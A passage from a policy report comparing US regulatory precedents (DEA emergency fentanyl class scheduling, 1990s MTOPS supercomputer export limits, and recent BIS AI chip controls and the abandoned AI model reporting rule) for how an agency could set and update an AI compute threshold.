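For a temporary order, the DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and significance, and the risk to public health. It must find that control is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It then publishes a notice of intent, informs HHS, and waits at least 30 days. The order can take effect the day it is published and lasts two years. The DEA can add a third year if it has begun permanent proceedings. Congress originally allowed one year plus six months and doubled both periods in 2012, according to notes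 in the U.S. Code.

The DEA does not have to take public comments, as it reads the law, because Congress told it to act by order and set out a separate procedure. It cited good cause only as a fallback. It also concluded that it did not need White House review or a small-business analysis, and did not have to observe the waiting period for major rules. The statute bars courts from reviewing a temporary order, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. OSHA's emergency vaccination standard had no such protection.

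### One order for thousands of substances

The DEA was still listing substances by name that winter. It gave notice for seven fentanyl variants on 13 December 2017, in its earlier *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), and issued the order 50 days later, on 1 February 2018. For the class-wide order, the DEA wrote to HHS on 6 November, received a reply with no objection on 29 November, and published its notice on 29 December. It issued that order on 6 February, 92 days after the letter and 39 days after the notice. Banning thousands of substances thus took less time after the notice than banning seven, because the statutory steps are the same however many substances an order covers.

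The order defines the class by chemical structure. A fentanyl molecule consists of several connected parts, including rings of atoms, and the definition lists five ways of changing them:

- replacing the phenyl ring at one end with another single ring
- attaching certain chemical groups to the phenethyl section, which contains that ring
- attaching certain groups to the piperidine ring in the middle
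- replacing the aniline ring with another aromatic ring
- replacing the propionyl group with another group of the same general type, called an acyl group

Any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways belongs to the class, unless it is scheduled separately or federally approved as a medicine. The DEA could not name every member, since many did not yet exist. It promised to publish names as it identified them, and its *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019) added details of five. But the ban applied from the first day, whether or not a substance had been named.

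The DEA had no history of abuse to cite for substances that nobody had made, so it relied on the record of chemically related ones. It argued that similar structures produce similar effects, and that traffickers would keep inventing variants until the law covered them in advance.

### Ten extensions

The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. To make it permanent, the DEA needed HHS to complete the eight-factor assessment for the entire class. The order's breadth made it hard to evade, but it also made the class hard to assess. HHS had not finished by March 2021, and its officials told GAO they were not sure anyone could, given the number of substances involved.

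Congress extended the order on the day it was due to expire. The operative part of the *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act* is a single sentence that keeps the DEA's regulation in effect until a stated date, so later extensions could simply change the date.

| Date | Step | Control then due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2018 | DEA issues the class-wide order | 6 February 2020 |
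| 6 February 2020 | Congress passes the first extension | 6 May 2021 |
| 15 March 2025 | Congress passes the tenth extension | 30 September 2025 |
| 16 July 2025 | The President signs the permanent statute | No end date |

Some extensions were very short. Members at a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing on 2 December heard that control would end in late January, and that a spending bill introduced that morning would move the date to 18 February. The ten extensions together added just under five years and eight months, an average of less than seven months each.

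Congress passed the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act) (2025), which copies the DEA's five-part definition into statute. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but unlisted substances that meet it are still illegal.

The statute came seven years and five months after the order, about 30 times as long as the DEA had taken to issue it. That comparison overstates the agency's speed, because the order was only temporary. The DEA never completed a permanent rule for the class, so Congress was faster at establishing permanent control. Congress also had more to settle, including prison sentences and access for researchers. Rival bills handled these issues differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

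### Harmless substances and long sentences

Critics objected that a definition based on structure alone would cover some substances that are harmless or even useful. Officials at HHS and the White House drug policy office agreed this was possible. The DEA said it had drafted the definition to exclude substances with no known risk, and the definition does leave out benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, two close relatives of fentanyl with no potential for abuse. By March 2021 HHS had analysed 15 members of the class and found that all had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. This supports the DEA's definition, but 15 is a small share of the thousands of substances in the class, and if HHS chose ones already on the market, they were probably more dangerous than the rest.

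Under the class definition, prosecutors no longer have to prove that a substance acts like fentanyl, so a defendant could go to prison over one that does nothing. The HALT Act applies mandatory minimum sentences to the class, including ten years for offences involving 100 grams or more, according to Congress Docket. More than 100 civil rights groups had raised concerns by the time of the 2021 hearing. A letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned of more pretrial detention and wider racial disparities in prison.

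Researchers complained to GAO that getting every approval needed to study a Schedule I drug can take more than a year, although the DEA had approved all 28 applicants who wanted to study fentanyl-related substances. The HALT Act eases this by letting scientists already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs start a project 30 days after notifying the DEA, if the project has certain federal funding or permission for drug trials.

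Congress did not include a quicker way to remove harmless substances from class-wide control in the HALT Act, though a federal working group had recommended one in 2019 and the Biden administration had proposed one in 2021. The DEA must still use the ordinary eight-factor process to remove a single substance, though it banned thousands after considering three factors. Right on Crime, a conservative campaign for criminal justice reform, called the original order understandable as an emergency measure but limited as a permanent solution.

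### Did the class order work?

Laboratory reports suggest that the class order may have discouraged new fentanyl variants. GAO counted 7,058 reports of variants that were not individually scheduled in 2016 and 2017, and only 787 in the next two years. However, the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of 11 variants that the DEA had scheduled by name shortly before the class order. If the earlier figure includes those 11, as seems likely, the comparable fall is from 7,058 to 5,852, or about 17 percent. The count of 787 is still encouraging, because new variants were the order's target. GAO did not try to establish the cause, and China's class-wide ban of May 2019 may also have contributed.

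Prosecutors rarely used the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that federal courts sentenced three people for trafficking in the class in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, compared with 1,918 for trafficking in fentanyl. This could mean that the order was unnecessary, as opponents can argue, or that it deterred traffickers, as supporters can.

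The order did not stop the wider epidemic. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, argued that it had failed to reduce either deaths or trafficking. Deaths are a demanding measure of the order's success, because most of the trade was in ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation. Traffickers also found new supply routes. Between fiscal year 2018 and the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, border seizures of fentanyl and related substances shipped from China fell from 352 to 10, while seizures of those shipped from Mexico rose from 220 to 669.

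The definition also misses some dangerous drugs, such as opioids unrelated to fentanyl and fentanyl variants with a change that is not among the five. A 2019 bill would have covered these by defining the class by a drug's effect on the brain's opioid receptors. Congress had already combined structure and effect in 2012, when it banned a class of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis. A substance belongs to that class only if it has one of five listed structures and laboratory tests show that it activates a particular receptor. This definition excludes inactive substances, but someone has to test each new substance.

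### Lessons for an AI threshold

A compute threshold is already a class definition, since it covers models that nobody has built yet. A list of named models would need an update with nearly every release. Congress could adopt the DEA's 2018 fentanyl wording in 2025 because the relation between a molecule's structure and its effects does not change. A compute threshold lacks this advantage, since the relation between training compute and capability is not fixed. A capability-based definition would require tests, as the cannabinoid law does.

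Because the fentanyl class is defined broadly, a person can go to prison over a harmless chemical that falls within it. A broad definition is easier to defend for AI, provided it triggers only light duties such as testing and reporting.

An emergency power like the DEA's could let an AI agency set a binding threshold within weeks, but the agency would still need a way to make it permanent. If the statute required the agency to assess every model in the class first, it would face the same problem as HHS, because some of those models would not exist yet. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency rely on tests of a representative sample.

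Without a workable permanent procedure, the agency would depend on Congress to act before the order expired. At the growth rate Epoch AI projects, the largest training runs would grow about 20-fold during a two-year order and nearly 100-fold over three years. Fentanyl was also an easier case because no lawful industry was selling the banned substances, while AI developers would have a direct commercial interest in the outcome. A temporary order lapses if Congress does nothing, so opponents would only have to block a vote. By contrast, when the EPA misses an air quality review, the old limit stays in force.

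Repeated extensions would not update an outdated number either. Each fentanyl extension changed only the expiry date and kept the 2018 definition, which did little harm because the chemistry had not changed. Extending a compute threshold in the same way would preserve a number chosen for models several generations old, unless Congress also let the agency revise it while the order was in force.

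## Supercomputer export limits and a computing threshold that kept moving

Computers kept changing while the US government tried to control their export. In 1991 the Department of Commerce began using a measure of computing speed to decide which machines companies needed a licence to export. Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose from 195 to 190,000 units, nearly a thousandfold. Each of the later increases took days or months to put into effect, but the government took more than five years to replace the measure after its own experts agreed that it no longer worked.

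### What the limit measured and what it required

The export limits used a unit called the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated a rating for each chip and computer from its design. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons programmes, which could use them to simulate nuclear explosions or design missiles.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe the rules in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report. Starting in January 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. US companies could sell any computer to close allies in Tier 1 and almost none to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea. The main dispute was over Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. To sell a Tier 3 buyer a computer above the limit, a company needed a licence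 from Commerce, which reviewed applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

The table gives the licence limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, or for exports generally before the tiers existed. Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000. The figures for commercial machines come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Lasted | Commercial machines around that time (MTOPS) |
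|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years | Supercomputers had recently been in the low hundreds |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Under 2 years | – |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 3 years 9 months | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months | Linked ordinary computers: about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months | Four-chip computer: 24,000 |
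| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 months | Eight-chip computer: 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years 3 months | 32-chip server: 190,000; desktop in 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |

In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it announced increases in February 2000, August 2000 and January 2001. It kept this voluntary promise much better than the EPA has kept its legal duty to review air quality limits. One likely reason is that the industry was pressing for the reviews, since every increase freed companies from a restriction.

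The limit rose 27-fold in the two and a half years from July 1999, when it was still 7,000 MTOPS. Part of that rise made up for almost four years in which the limit had not changed. Epoch AI's main projection for the largest AI training runs implies 45-fold growth over the same length of time. To keep a compute threshold in step with the frontier, an agency would therefore have to raise it somewhat faster than the government raised the MTOPS limit in its busiest period.

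### Following the market

The government could raise the limit quickly partly because it used a simple test. It asked the industry which machines would soon be on general sale and set the limit just above them. In August 2000 it expected eight-chip computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 limit matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

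Congress had also required the President to assess the military uses of computers up to each new level. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known uses, although the Defense Department had the full list, and did not explain how any of the 22 would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found that the justification had focused on availability, and IT World Canada's *GAO* quotes its conclusion that the increases "were not adequately justified".

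The government reasonably argued that a US licence requirement mostly hurts US companies if a buyer in China can get a machine from many other sellers. The Defense Department added that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that many could run on almost any machine. But a computer is just as useful for weapons work after it becomes common. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, far below the export limits in 2000.

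### The waiting period set by Congress

The 1996 rules let civilian buyers in Russia and China import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory then reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and US officials traced a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute.

In November 1997 Congress added its own threshold in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. A company that wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The company also had to report on the shipment afterwards. The President could raise this notification level, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days.

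The government now had to update both the licence limit, which it could change by itself, and the notification level, which was subject to the statutory wait. The dates below come from three rules issued by Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration: *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and a rule of March 2002.

| New level | Announced | Licence limit changed | Notification level changed | Wait required by statute |
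|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 3 August 2000 | After 71 days | After 207 days | 180 days |
| 85,000 | 10 January 2001 | After 9 days | After 69 days | 60 days |
| 190,000 | 2 January 2002 | After 60 days | After 60 days | 60 days |

Commerce was responsible for the 71 days in 2000 and the nine days in 2001. In 2002 it raised the licence limit on the same day as the notification level, so the statute effectively set the date for both. Commerce skipped notice and comment each time because the APA exempts rules involving a military or foreign affairs function.

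In October 2000, Congress cut the wait from 180 days to 60, but the increase to 28,000 was already pending and kept its original effective date of 26 February 2001. Exporters had waited nearly seven months for that notification level, and the increase to 85,000 replaced it 22 days later, on 20 March.

The original 2,000 level stayed in force for 26 months, until January 2000, but the statutory wait accounts for only the last six. For the first 20 months, the President had not sent Congress a report proposing a change.

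The statute also made it harder to drop the controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending them because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. Officials also had to check how foreign buyers were using the machines. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers too slow to still be controlled.

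### Why the measure failed

The MTOPS limit applied to each computer separately, but by the late 1990s a buyer could link many cheap computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. An advisory committee told Commerce in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, nearly six times the licence limit announced two months later. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

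Raising the limit on a single machine could not stop a Chinese buyer from importing dozens of small computers without a licence and linking them at home. The rating was also becoming less accurate for single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and left out how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or moved it between components, so two computers that performed equally well could fall on opposite sides of the limit.

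Clusters could not fully replace supercomputers. They reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel machines, and officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said they were harder to operate than to build. Some problems also cannot be split into parts that run at the same time. A limit on individual machines may therefore still have had some value, but it no longer did what the government claimed.

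The government was warned repeatedly. A classified US study predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the end of the decade. In 1995, a Stanford team working for Commerce and Defense concluded that linked computers would make high-performance computing uncontrollable. GAO reported that by December 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid and needed replacing.

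### Five years to find a replacement

Every alternative had problems. Commerce's advisers considered counting processors, but the industry could not agree on how to define one. They rejected a measure based on power consumption because two equally capable computers could score differently if their cases were different sizes. They thought Linpack, a standard speed test, deserved more study, though results varied with the operating system and some in the industry feared that designers would find ways around any test. None of the three would have solved the problem of clusters.

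Other experts proposed tying the limit to a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would adjust automatically. An AI agency could similarly set a threshold relative to the largest training run, but the computer rankings had the advantage of being public. Another group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought no single measure could work and wanted to abandon the controls.

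GAO recommended that Commerce convene an expert panel to compare the options. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the problem, but gave GAO no evidence of a comprehensive study when it asked. GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the final steps. The Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's needs in 2004. In April 2005 the United States proposed a new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, and the members agreed to it that December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April.

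The replacement came five years and four months after GAO's report. More than four of those years passed before the United States made its proposal. International agreement took another eight months, and the statutory wait was only 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought Congress might need to approve the change because the 1997 act referred to MTOPS, but the President used the act's ordinary reporting procedure.

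The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in scientific work. The exporter takes the number of such operations a computer can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by 0.3, or by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the limit for Tier 3 was 0.75. Under that limit, a non-vector computer that could perform 2 trillion operations per second scored 0.6 and needed no licence, but a vector machine of the same speed scored 1.8 and needed one.

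The formula did not bring clusters under control. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers, and it focused on specialised machines that were harder to copy. It expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications every six months. By then, the old limit was apparently producing only about seven in that period.

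Changing the unit also meant rewriting about 20 provisions that contained an MTOPS figure. One provision included a 500 MTOPS exemption that had applied to no controlled computer since 1998. Officials had repeatedly overlooked it when raising the main limits. The new rule also introduced mistakes, which the bureau fixed in March 2007 with *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007).

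Even raising the new number could be slow. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that the Wassenaar members agreed to an increase in December 2009, but the President did not report it to Congress until February 2011, so the 60-day wait began 14 months after the agreement.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

An AI agency might not be able to match the nine-day update of January 2001. The government could exempt computer export rules from notice and comment by treating them as a military and foreign affairs matter, but a domestic safety rule for AI developers would probably not qualify.

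The bureau's own record suggests how much difference public comment makes. In June 2002 it asked whether it should change a separate 33,000 MTOPS limit on exports of computer technology and software. All four comments it received favoured a change. It published a proposal in October 2003, and its final rule took effect in November 2004 (Bureau of Industry and Security (2004)). The process took 29 months, 12 of them after the proposal, though the rule also added a new review of foreign nationals and so did more than change the limit.

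Developers could not evade a limit on training compute by linking computers, because the limit applies to all the operations in a training run, however many machines perform them. They can still get around it through inference compute or distillation, and raising the threshold would not prevent this, just as it would not prevent clustering.

An AI agency could start looking for a better measure before the current one fails. In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, companies and academics to discuss MTOPS. They judged it still adequate for single processors but advised re-evaluating any such measure every two years. A statute that requires regular reviews of a compute threshold could likewise require the agency to test whether training compute still predicts what models can do, and let it adopt another measure if it doesn't.

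## Chip controls and the unfinished AI reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that replaced the MTOPS limit in 2006, has more recently issued rules on AI chips and proposed one on AI models. BIS used notice and comment for the proposed rule, which would have required developers to report on their largest models, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. BIS issued its main chip rules without prior comment, and the latest of them took effect three days after its release.

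### The reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing Commerce to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations. The order also covered large computing clusters. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the cluster threshold as a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with very fast networking.

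The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It issued the survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, according to its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep US industry ready to supply the military, lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so the survey, like NHTSA's crash-reporting order, did not need a new rule. However, it reached only companies that BIS already knew about.

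BIS released the proposed rule on 9 September 2024 (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024) and published it two days later, 317 days after the executive order. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any model or cluster above the thresholds that they were developing or planned to develop within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The government wanted to know how companies protected their models from theft and what they had found when they tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting.

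The public had 30 days to comment, until 11 October, which was half the period that executive orders recommend for significant rules. BIS proposed keeping the placeholder threshold of 10^26 for models, more than ten months after it received the power to choose a different one. This may have been reasonable, because no model had yet exceeded that threshold. BIS also asked for comments on the thresholds and said it expected to update them as technology advanced.

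President Trump took office 101 days after comments closed and revoked the executive order the same day. In O'Connell's study, the Commerce Department took an average of 215 days to finish a rule after proposing it. At that pace, BIS would have finished in mid-April 2025. To finish before the inauguration, it would have had to publish the proposal by mid-June 2024.

BIS had issued no final rule when the order was revoked, and none seems to have followed. The revocation did not remove BIS's legal power to require the reports, because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegated that power. A new administration that wanted the reports could have continued the rulemaking. If BIS had finished the rule, an administration that opposed it could still have repealed it, but only through a new rulemaking or a vote in Congress.

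The rule might also have been hard to defend in court. Because its authority came from a defence law, BIS had to explain at length why information about AI safety mattered to military suppliers. It argued, for instance, that missile launchers and aircraft use AI models, so the government needs to know whether those models are reliable. That argument is fair for some of the rule's questions, but a developer of a consumer chatbot could have replied that Congress passed the law to secure military supplies. Employers made a similar argument to the Supreme Court when they said OSHA's vaccination standard went beyond workplace safety.

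### The chip rules

Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. BIS has changed these controls often. The table lists the main changes and the event that most plausibly prompted each.

| Rule | Likely trigger | Released or published | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI chip limits | No single event | 7 October 2022 | October 2022, in stages |
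| Revised chip limits | Chips redesigned to fit the first limits | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
| Advanced memory and chip-making | No single event | 5 December 2024 | 2 December, with some duties from 31 December |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No single event | 13 January 2025 | Compliance due 15 May 2025, never enforced |
| Easier licences for Nvidia's H200 | White House decision of December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
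| Rented chips abroad | Chinese firms renting chips in other countries | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

BIS usually puts a rule into effect within a month of releasing it, but the full cycle is much longer. BIS released the revised limits 375 days after the first ones, and the December 2024 changes took effect 412 days after that. These gaps are close to Cato's median of 401 days for a major rule, although Cato measured the length of a single rulemaking, not the time between rules. The similarity suggests that dropping the comment stage may not produce a new threshold every few months.

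### Chips built to fit the limit

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which needed no licence. It had the same processing power as the controlled A100, but its connection to other chips was slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS took about a year to respond. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the October 2023 rules kept the licence requirement for China and closed loopholes, and that the press expected further updates at least annually. The new test was based on processing power instead of connection speed. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that it needed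 licences for the H20 as well, and a few months later said it would grant them.

A manufacturer can design a chip to stay under a published threshold more easily than a regulator can change the threshold. Nvidia had a large market to keep and could modify an existing design, while BIS had to settle on a new measure that would cover the modified chip but not ordinary ones. AI developers would have a similar advantage under a compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 could cut it by a tenth to avoid reporting and lose very little capability.

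The rules restricted where companies could ship chips, so the next way round them was to rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could do this in South-East Asia, among other places. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre gives a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to a large amount of computing power. It exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

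BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. With 8-bit numbers, which developers can use for much of training, the limit equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. Chips at that limit would have to run continuously at full speed for just over two years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore well below what a company needs for a frontier training run, and if BIS aims to prevent such runs, it could probably leave the limit unchanged for some time. As training methods improve, though, a customer who stays below the limit will be able to do more each year.

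The limit also covers "linked data centers" that share work. Harned had pointed out that the 2023 executive order counted only single data centres, at a time when researchers were learning to spread training over several. Under the 2026 rule, if a Chinese developer split one training run between small sites, the operators would still need a licence, because the shared work links the sites. A company that only wanted to run finished models could perhaps rent 300 chips at each of several unconnected sites without a licence.

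How quickly BIS dealt with renting depends on when one thinks the problem became clear. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on it in January 2026, ten months before the rule appeared, and the chairman of the House committee on China said that Chinese companies had exploited such loopholes for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the first report of the scandal to 29 October, 18 days before the rule.

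Officials can hardly have written the rule from scratch in 18 days. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it long-awaited, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Officials also faced unusual pressure from above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

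### Why chip rules can skip comment

Commerce skipped comment on the MTOPS limits under the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Congress went further in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export control decisions from the APA's rulemaking procedure and its provisions for judicial review. BIS therefore doesn't have to show good cause when it skips prior comment. A company challenging a chip rule can't bring the usual claim that the agency ignored evidence or explained itself badly, though it can still argue that the rule is unconstitutional.

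BIS has sensible reasons for issuing chip controls without taking comments first. If it proposed a limit and spent a year answering comments, Chinese companies would buy chips in the meantime. Export controls are also part of negotiations with other governments, which officials don't want to conduct in a public docket. BIS still usually invites comments once the rule is in force.

It has even quicker tools. It can impose a licence requirement by informing a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk, without changing the rule for anyone else. The November rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add to a list of countries where smuggling is a special concern. The list initially consists of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

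The exemption explains only part of the difference between the chip rules and the reporting rule. BIS took 317 days after the executive order to propose the reporting rule, and skipping the comment stage would not have shortened that. In the same 15 months, it issued at least four interim rules on chips and related technology. The simplest explanation is that the government cared more about chips, though a different office handled the reporting rule, so the staff may not have been interchangeable, and the survey had already given BIS some of the information it wanted.

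An agency that regulated domestic AI safety would not have this exemption. Congress could write a similar one into an AI statute, but the argument for it would be weaker. Domestic companies would lose the chance to comment on a rule before it was issued and most of their ability to challenge it in court afterwards, and fear of stockpiling would justify that for only a few rules.

### The limit on model weights

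BIS has used its export powers on AI models themselves once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

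The control started at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in the executive order, but it exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The threshold would therefore have risen when a developer published a stronger open model, without any action by BIS. At first, only the fixed 10^26 figure would have mattered, because no model had yet passed it.

The control would have stopped covering closed models once equally good ones could be downloaded, since an adversary would then gain little by stealing them. This would have required no review every five years and no staff to conduct one. But the threshold could only rise, so if better methods let a developer train a dangerous closed model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the control would not have covered it. A single company, possibly a Chinese one, could also have loosened the US control by publishing its model's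 weights.

Export law has a more basic limitation as a tool for AI safety. BIS can stop a developer from sending closed weights to a buyer abroad, but it could not have used this control to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights openly, or to require a developer to test a model before releasing it in the United States.

### Errors and reversals

The moving limit was never tested. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as both the compliance date and the comment deadline. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Companies that had spent four months preparing, and anyone still writing a comment, learned two days before the deadline that their work was unnecessary.

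The reversal may have been right, since industry and several allied governments had protested and it is better to withdraw a bad rule quickly. But BIS announced the reversal without formally rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a promise to publish a formal notice and a replacement rule. The formal rescission came with the remote-access rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the announcement. Until then, the rule remained in the regulations while officials had instructions not to enforce it.

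This caused confusion because the AI Diffusion Rule had restated some older requirements alongside its new ones. One of the older requirements, from November 2023, was a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it was unclear whether it had lapsed with the rule. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance confirming that the requirement had been in force throughout, so a company that had assumed otherwise could have broken the law in the meantime.

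BIS has reversed itself other times. In late 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later it suspended the change for a year through a notice in the Federal Register. In January 2026 it began reviewing license applications for H200 chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped.

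Most of these reversals followed changes in policy, and public comment would probably not have prevented them. It might have slowed them, since repealing a rule made through notice and comment ordinarily requires another round of notice and comment.

Readers outside the agency can often spot plain mistakes in a rule. In April 2024, BIS corrected "inadvertent errors" in its October 2023 rules, 162 days after publishing them, according to a BIS statement quoted in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). In January 2025, six weeks after its December rule, BIS issued another rule with "amendments and clarifications" in its title. Rules made with prior comment also contain errors, and there is no count to establish whether chip rules have more. Still, companies had to follow the faulty text until BIS corrected it.

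Some provisions of the November 2026 rule also surprised the industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". Chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those without a separate approval. If BIS had published a proposal first, these designers could have raised the problem before the rule bound them.

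The comment period remains open until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. If the comments reveal a serious mistake in that part of the rule, BIS will have 29 days between the close of comments and the licence deadline to correct it.

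## Court challenges that stop or delay a rule

Congress has shielded chip controls from most lawsuits under the APA, but a domestic rule on frontier models would not have that protection. Opponents could sue as soon as the agency published the final rule, and a court could suspend or cancel it. Courts stopped both the 2015 Clean Power Plan, a climate rule for power stations, and the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 ban on non-compete clauses before any company had to comply.

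### Stays, injunctions and vacatur

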